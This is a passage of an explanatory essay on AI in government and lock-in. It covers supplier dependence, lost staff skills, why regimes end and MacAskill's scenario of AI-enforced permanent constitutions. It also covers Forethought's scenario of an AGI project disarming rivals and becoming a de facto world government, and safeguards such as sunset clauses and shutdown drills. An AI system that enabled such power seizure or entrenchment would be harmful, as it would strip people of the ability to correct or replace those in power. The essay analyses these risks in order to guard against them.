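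The safeguards include limiting how many drafts political leaders can test, separating the people who review a policy from those who carry it out, and enabling courts to reverse abuses quickly. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might also leave fewer grey areas to exploit, which could cancel the effect. The model predicts that after a change of government, decisions that are procedurally correct but publicly disputed will be more common where AI review is widespread, but nobody has yet tested it against data.

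Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives a real example of the human resistance that automation could remove. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, some military commanders refused orders. An AI system that obeys whoever holds office would not have refused. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic warnings to oversight bodies, and more work on training government systems to follow the law instead of only their instructions. That training would help most against plainly illegal orders, and less against the minister's size requirement, whose legality is open to argument.

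### Suppliers and lost skills

AI companies are poorly placed to stop a government from misusing their systems. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, so they may not know what officials are doing. But a supplier can gain a lot of power over an agency. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes companies that train a model, own the infrastructure it runs on and change the terms of use unilaterally. Users who switch to a rival can't take their history and adjustments with them.

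Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for its AI system, and a competitor offers an equally good one for $7 million. Moving the records and testing the new system would cost $20 million. Over five years, staying would cost $50 million and switching $55 million, so the agency stays. The supplier could raise its price to almost $11 million a year before switching became cheaper. If the agency owned its records and test cases and could switch for $5 million, the supplier could charge no more than $8 million a year without losing the contract. A supplier that is expensive to leave can also resist other demands, such as giving auditors full access.

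Stanger doubts that companies can solve this by creating their own overseers. Facebook put more than $200 million into an independent Oversight Board, but Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it.

An agency that can afford to leave its AI supplier may still lack the staff to do the work itself. Suppose an AI system takes over from 400 caseworkers, and the agency stops hiring. If 10 percent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, about 139 are left after ten years and 49 after twenty, and they may not have decided a claim for most of that time. If each can train two recruits in two years, and the recruits can then train others, getting from 49 back to 400 takes about four years even if nobody else leaves. The minister would still have the legal power to switch the system off, but doing so would leave most claimants waiting for their money.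 Peterson likewise expects later governments to undo only part of a large inherited system, because restructuring costs more as the system grows.

Stanger suggests giving community-run AI systems an expiry date, so that they continue only if the community votes to renew them. Governments could do the same, but legislators will renew even a bad system if there is no other way to pay benefits. An agency could reduce this problem by having people decide a random tenth of claims. In this example, that would keep the skills of about 40 caseworkers current. They couldn't take over all the work at once, but they could handle the most urgent claims and train others. Their decisions would also provide an independent check on the system's, which is the kind of evidence the carpenter needed before she could reasonably trust the tax office.

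## Would a new arrangement be permanent?

Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. An agency losing its caseworkers is not lock-in, because it can train new ones within a few years. Whether AI could cause lock-in depends partly on why earlier regimes ended and which of those causes AI could remove.

### Why past regimes ended

An autocrat's death in office rarely brings down the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority) that 87 percent of the regimes were still in power a year later and 76 percent after five years. Only 32 percent of regimes lasted five years after other changes of leader, such as coups. The people around a dead leader were mostly his supporters, and they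 risk their own positions if they fight over the succession.

Successors can still change what a regime does. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) finds that a nonviolent uprising is much more likely to succeed when soldiers desert or stand by instead of attacking the crowd. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) finds that security forces are more likely to defect where the ruler has taken many different precautions against them. This helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly.

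*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated premodern states. In the simulation, growing neighbours annexed about 70 percent of states, and the rest collapsed from within. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but they all still collapsed as their populations outgrew the supply of elite positions.

Conditions also change, sometimes because of a state's own growth. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame the rising burden of administration. Their model can be written as

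$$\dot{x}=x\,(r-\Omega),\qquad \dot{\Omega}=\alpha\,\Omega$$

Here $x$ is the empire's territory and $r$ is the rate at which it would grow without any administrative burden. The burden, $\Omega$, grows at the rate $\alpha$. Suppose $r$ is 4 percent a year, the burden starts at 0.5 percent and $\alpha$ is 3 percent. Territory then grows for 69 years, after which it shrinks faster and faster.

The model fits fourteen empires, but all of them had already declined, so the sample could not have included a permanent one. Roman and his colleagues also removed some abrupt losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, when Brazil became independent. Their smooth curves therefore understate how suddenly an empire can break up.

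### How AI could remove these causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a complex set of goals and keep pursuing them for an extremely long time. MacAskill explains the argument by imagining a dominant military power that wants to keep a constitution forever. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the system's goal.
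2. Have all police and military machines obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the systems now in use still have the same goals.

Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose five sites each hold a copy, each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and engineers replace any lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in one year is one in 10 billion. The real risk would be much higher if one war could reach all five sites.

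Such a system would not age or need a successor, and its soldiers would not refuse orders. It might predict droughts and epidemics well enough to manage them, and its administrative costs might grow much more slowly than an empire's. Human rulers might also stay in power longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might design citizens who support the regime, and those citizens would need little surveillance.

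Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a lasting arrangement would be feasible, which could be true even if nobody wanted one or had the power to impose it. MacAskill makes the stronger claim that lasting effects are fairly likely. He expects rapid AI progress to concentrate power, and thinks people who gain power usually try to keep it.

But these lasting effects include much more than a constitution that never changes. He uses the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, in which a feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. One country's rise to dominance could count if it shaped everything that followed, even if that country's government later changed beyond recognition. Someone could therefore think lock-in in this sense is fairly likely and still doubt that any particular government will last.

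### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If an arrangement has the same chance $p$ of ending each year, it lasts $1/p$ years on average, and its chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-p)^t$.

| Yearly chance of ending | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Most modern autocracies have done worse than either row. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 2 percent of monarchies and 13 percent of military regimes ended each year. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy, so autocracy often outlasted the particular regime. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* estimates that countries remain autocracies for a median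 of 69 years and full democracies for a median of 244, with margins of error of 62 and 310 years.

The constant yearly chance is a strong assumption. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Surviving the first century would therefore have been a poor guide to a state's chances in the second. According to *Cliophysics*, the risk in some modern countries has started high, fallen and then risen again.

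The risk could also keep falling. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later period, their chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. If the chance stays at 10 percent per period, they have about a 35 percent chance of keeping power for ten periods, or 10,230 years, and will certainly lose it eventually. An arrangement can therefore be permanent only if the risk keeps shrinking quickly, and a long run of success doesn't prove that the risk will keep shrinking.

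Nobody could confirm through observation that an institution's yearly risk of breakdown is only 0.01 percent. Geddes and her colleagues' data cover 4,587 country-years, and at that rate the expected number of breakdowns in the whole set would be less than one. Anyone who promises that an institution will last 10,000 years therefore has to rely on arguments about how it works.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

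Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes one way a single group might gain enough power to attempt this. A project builds AGI, and its governing board decides the AGI's goals. The AGI soon helps build far more capable systems, which could automate most of the economy, raise a robot army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would then be a de facto world government, although nobody had set out to create one, and it could choose whether to give power back to others.

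This scenario depends on several assumptions:

- The developers know how to make the AGI pursue the goals they choose, and the board keeps control of those goals.
- AI improves so fast, and for so long, that a small lead becomes overwhelming.
- The project can manage without outside suppliers, such as the makers of chips and chipmaking equipment.
- No government or rival stops it in time.

If each assumption had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the scenario would have a one-in-sixteen chance. These odds are invented to illustrate how an outcome that depends on several uncertain assumptions can be unlikely but not negligible. The assumption about speed is especially important, because a few months' lead would matter this much only if AI progress became extremely fast.

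A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take control by force. A government project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared the model's weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

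Forethought nevertheless thinks a coalition of democracies is more desirable than a single government in this scenario, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. This protects people inside the coalition better than people outside it. Excluded countries might steal the weights or attack, so Forethought recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

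### Reasons to doubt permanence

Rival powers could wear down a locked-in regime. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one has rigid rules that hold its growth to 2 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent. After a century, the rigid country's economy would be less than two fifths the size of its rival's.

MacAskill replies that a weaker power could still survive if defence took far fewer resources than attack. He accepts that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but thinks settled star systems might be defensible indefinitely. Countries could also make treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. Each country would have to verify what the other's military AI was built to do, which would require much better methods for inspecting AI systems.

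**Errors in the goals.** Copying an AI system's goals perfectly also preserves any mistakes in them. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The Constitution they helped to write protected slavery, which the country abolished in 1865, after a civil war. A system that enforced the text of 1787 and allowed no amendments would have kept slavery. Some errors might end an arrangement by ruining the economy or provoking a revolt, but others would make it permanently worse. Errors are therefore a better reason to doubt that founders would get the future they wanted than to doubt that an arrangement could last.

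**Disagreement among those in control.** *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting the existing order and a costly rebellion. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. The model predicts that states are least stable when their leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they could only test how much the result depended on their assumptions.

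Replacing human factions with copies of one AI system might remove this problem. However, the human founders, whose interests would conflict, would first have to agree on the system's goals. Copies that share a goal could also disagree about facts. If one managed the army and another the harvest, they might give different advice about whether to fight a war. Reloading the original system could confirm what the goal was, but not which copy had made the better forecast.

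Inventions have often upset the existing order, and they could upset a new arrangement too. But MacAskill argues that discovery may end or slow down once people have found nearly everything there is to find. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

Nobody knows how long new discoveries will keep disrupting governance institutions. If two centuries of discovery remain and a new arrangement has a 1 percent risk of collapse each year, it has a 13 percent chance of surviving them. If AI compresses those discoveries into 20 years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance is 82 percent. But if the risk comes from the discoveries themselves, compressing them into fewer years doesn't improve the arrangement's chance of survival.

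### Keeping change possible

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless people renew it. Forethought suggests running the first AGI project under an interim agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years. People would then design the lasting institutions with more experience and AI's help. The members of Intelsat, an international satellite organization, used this kind of interim agreement.

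The agreement has to specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old board stays in office until everyone agrees on a new one, a member that benefits from the old terms can keep them by refusing to agree. A better default might let the board run essential services but forbid it to train new models or use force. The machines would also have to reject orders that exceeded those limits, because a board that controlled every soldier could otherwise ignore the date its term ends. A ten-year term could still be too long if it gave one party time to build a lead that others could never close.

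The US Constitution barred amendments against the slave trade until 1808, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people from the first day of that year. The Constitution also guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate, with no expiry date, and no amendment can remove a state's equal vote without that state's consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and in 2020 it had almost 70 times as many. Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power in the AGI project to stop countries from gaining power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. As the note acknowledges, this carries the same risk that votes will become less proportionate to population.

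Dividing control among several governments makes it harder for one to seize power, but it can also block reform. Suppose five governments share control, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting a needed change. A majority supports it 68 percent of the time, but all five support it only 8 percent of the time. It may be sensible to require unanimity for dangerous actions, such as using force, but only a majority for correcting or shutting down the system.

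People also need to be able to govern without the system, and a law can't guarantee this if they have lost the skills. A government could test itself by switching the system off in one region for two weeks each year and counting how many pensions, permits and emergency payments its staff still delivered. If they delivered only a third, the government would know that its power to shut the system down was mostly theoretical, and could hire and train people before it needed them.

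*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems, and compulsory human deliberation on the most important decisions. In the paper's simulation, milder measures such as procedures for contesting decisions delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but don't prevent it. The simulation is highly stylized, so these figures are not forecasts.

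Some things ought to be hard to change, such as the right to a fair trial, which is most valuable when a majority would like to take it away from someone. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time, if future AI-enforced institutions build on them. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. This threshold helps protect rights, but the Constitution has still been amended 27 times.

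AI could enforce rights and fair procedures, including the procedure for changing the rules, and leave policy to later generations. But even procedures reflect the views of the people who write them. If an AI system had permanently enforced the voting rules of 1787, nearly all women would have remained unable to vote.
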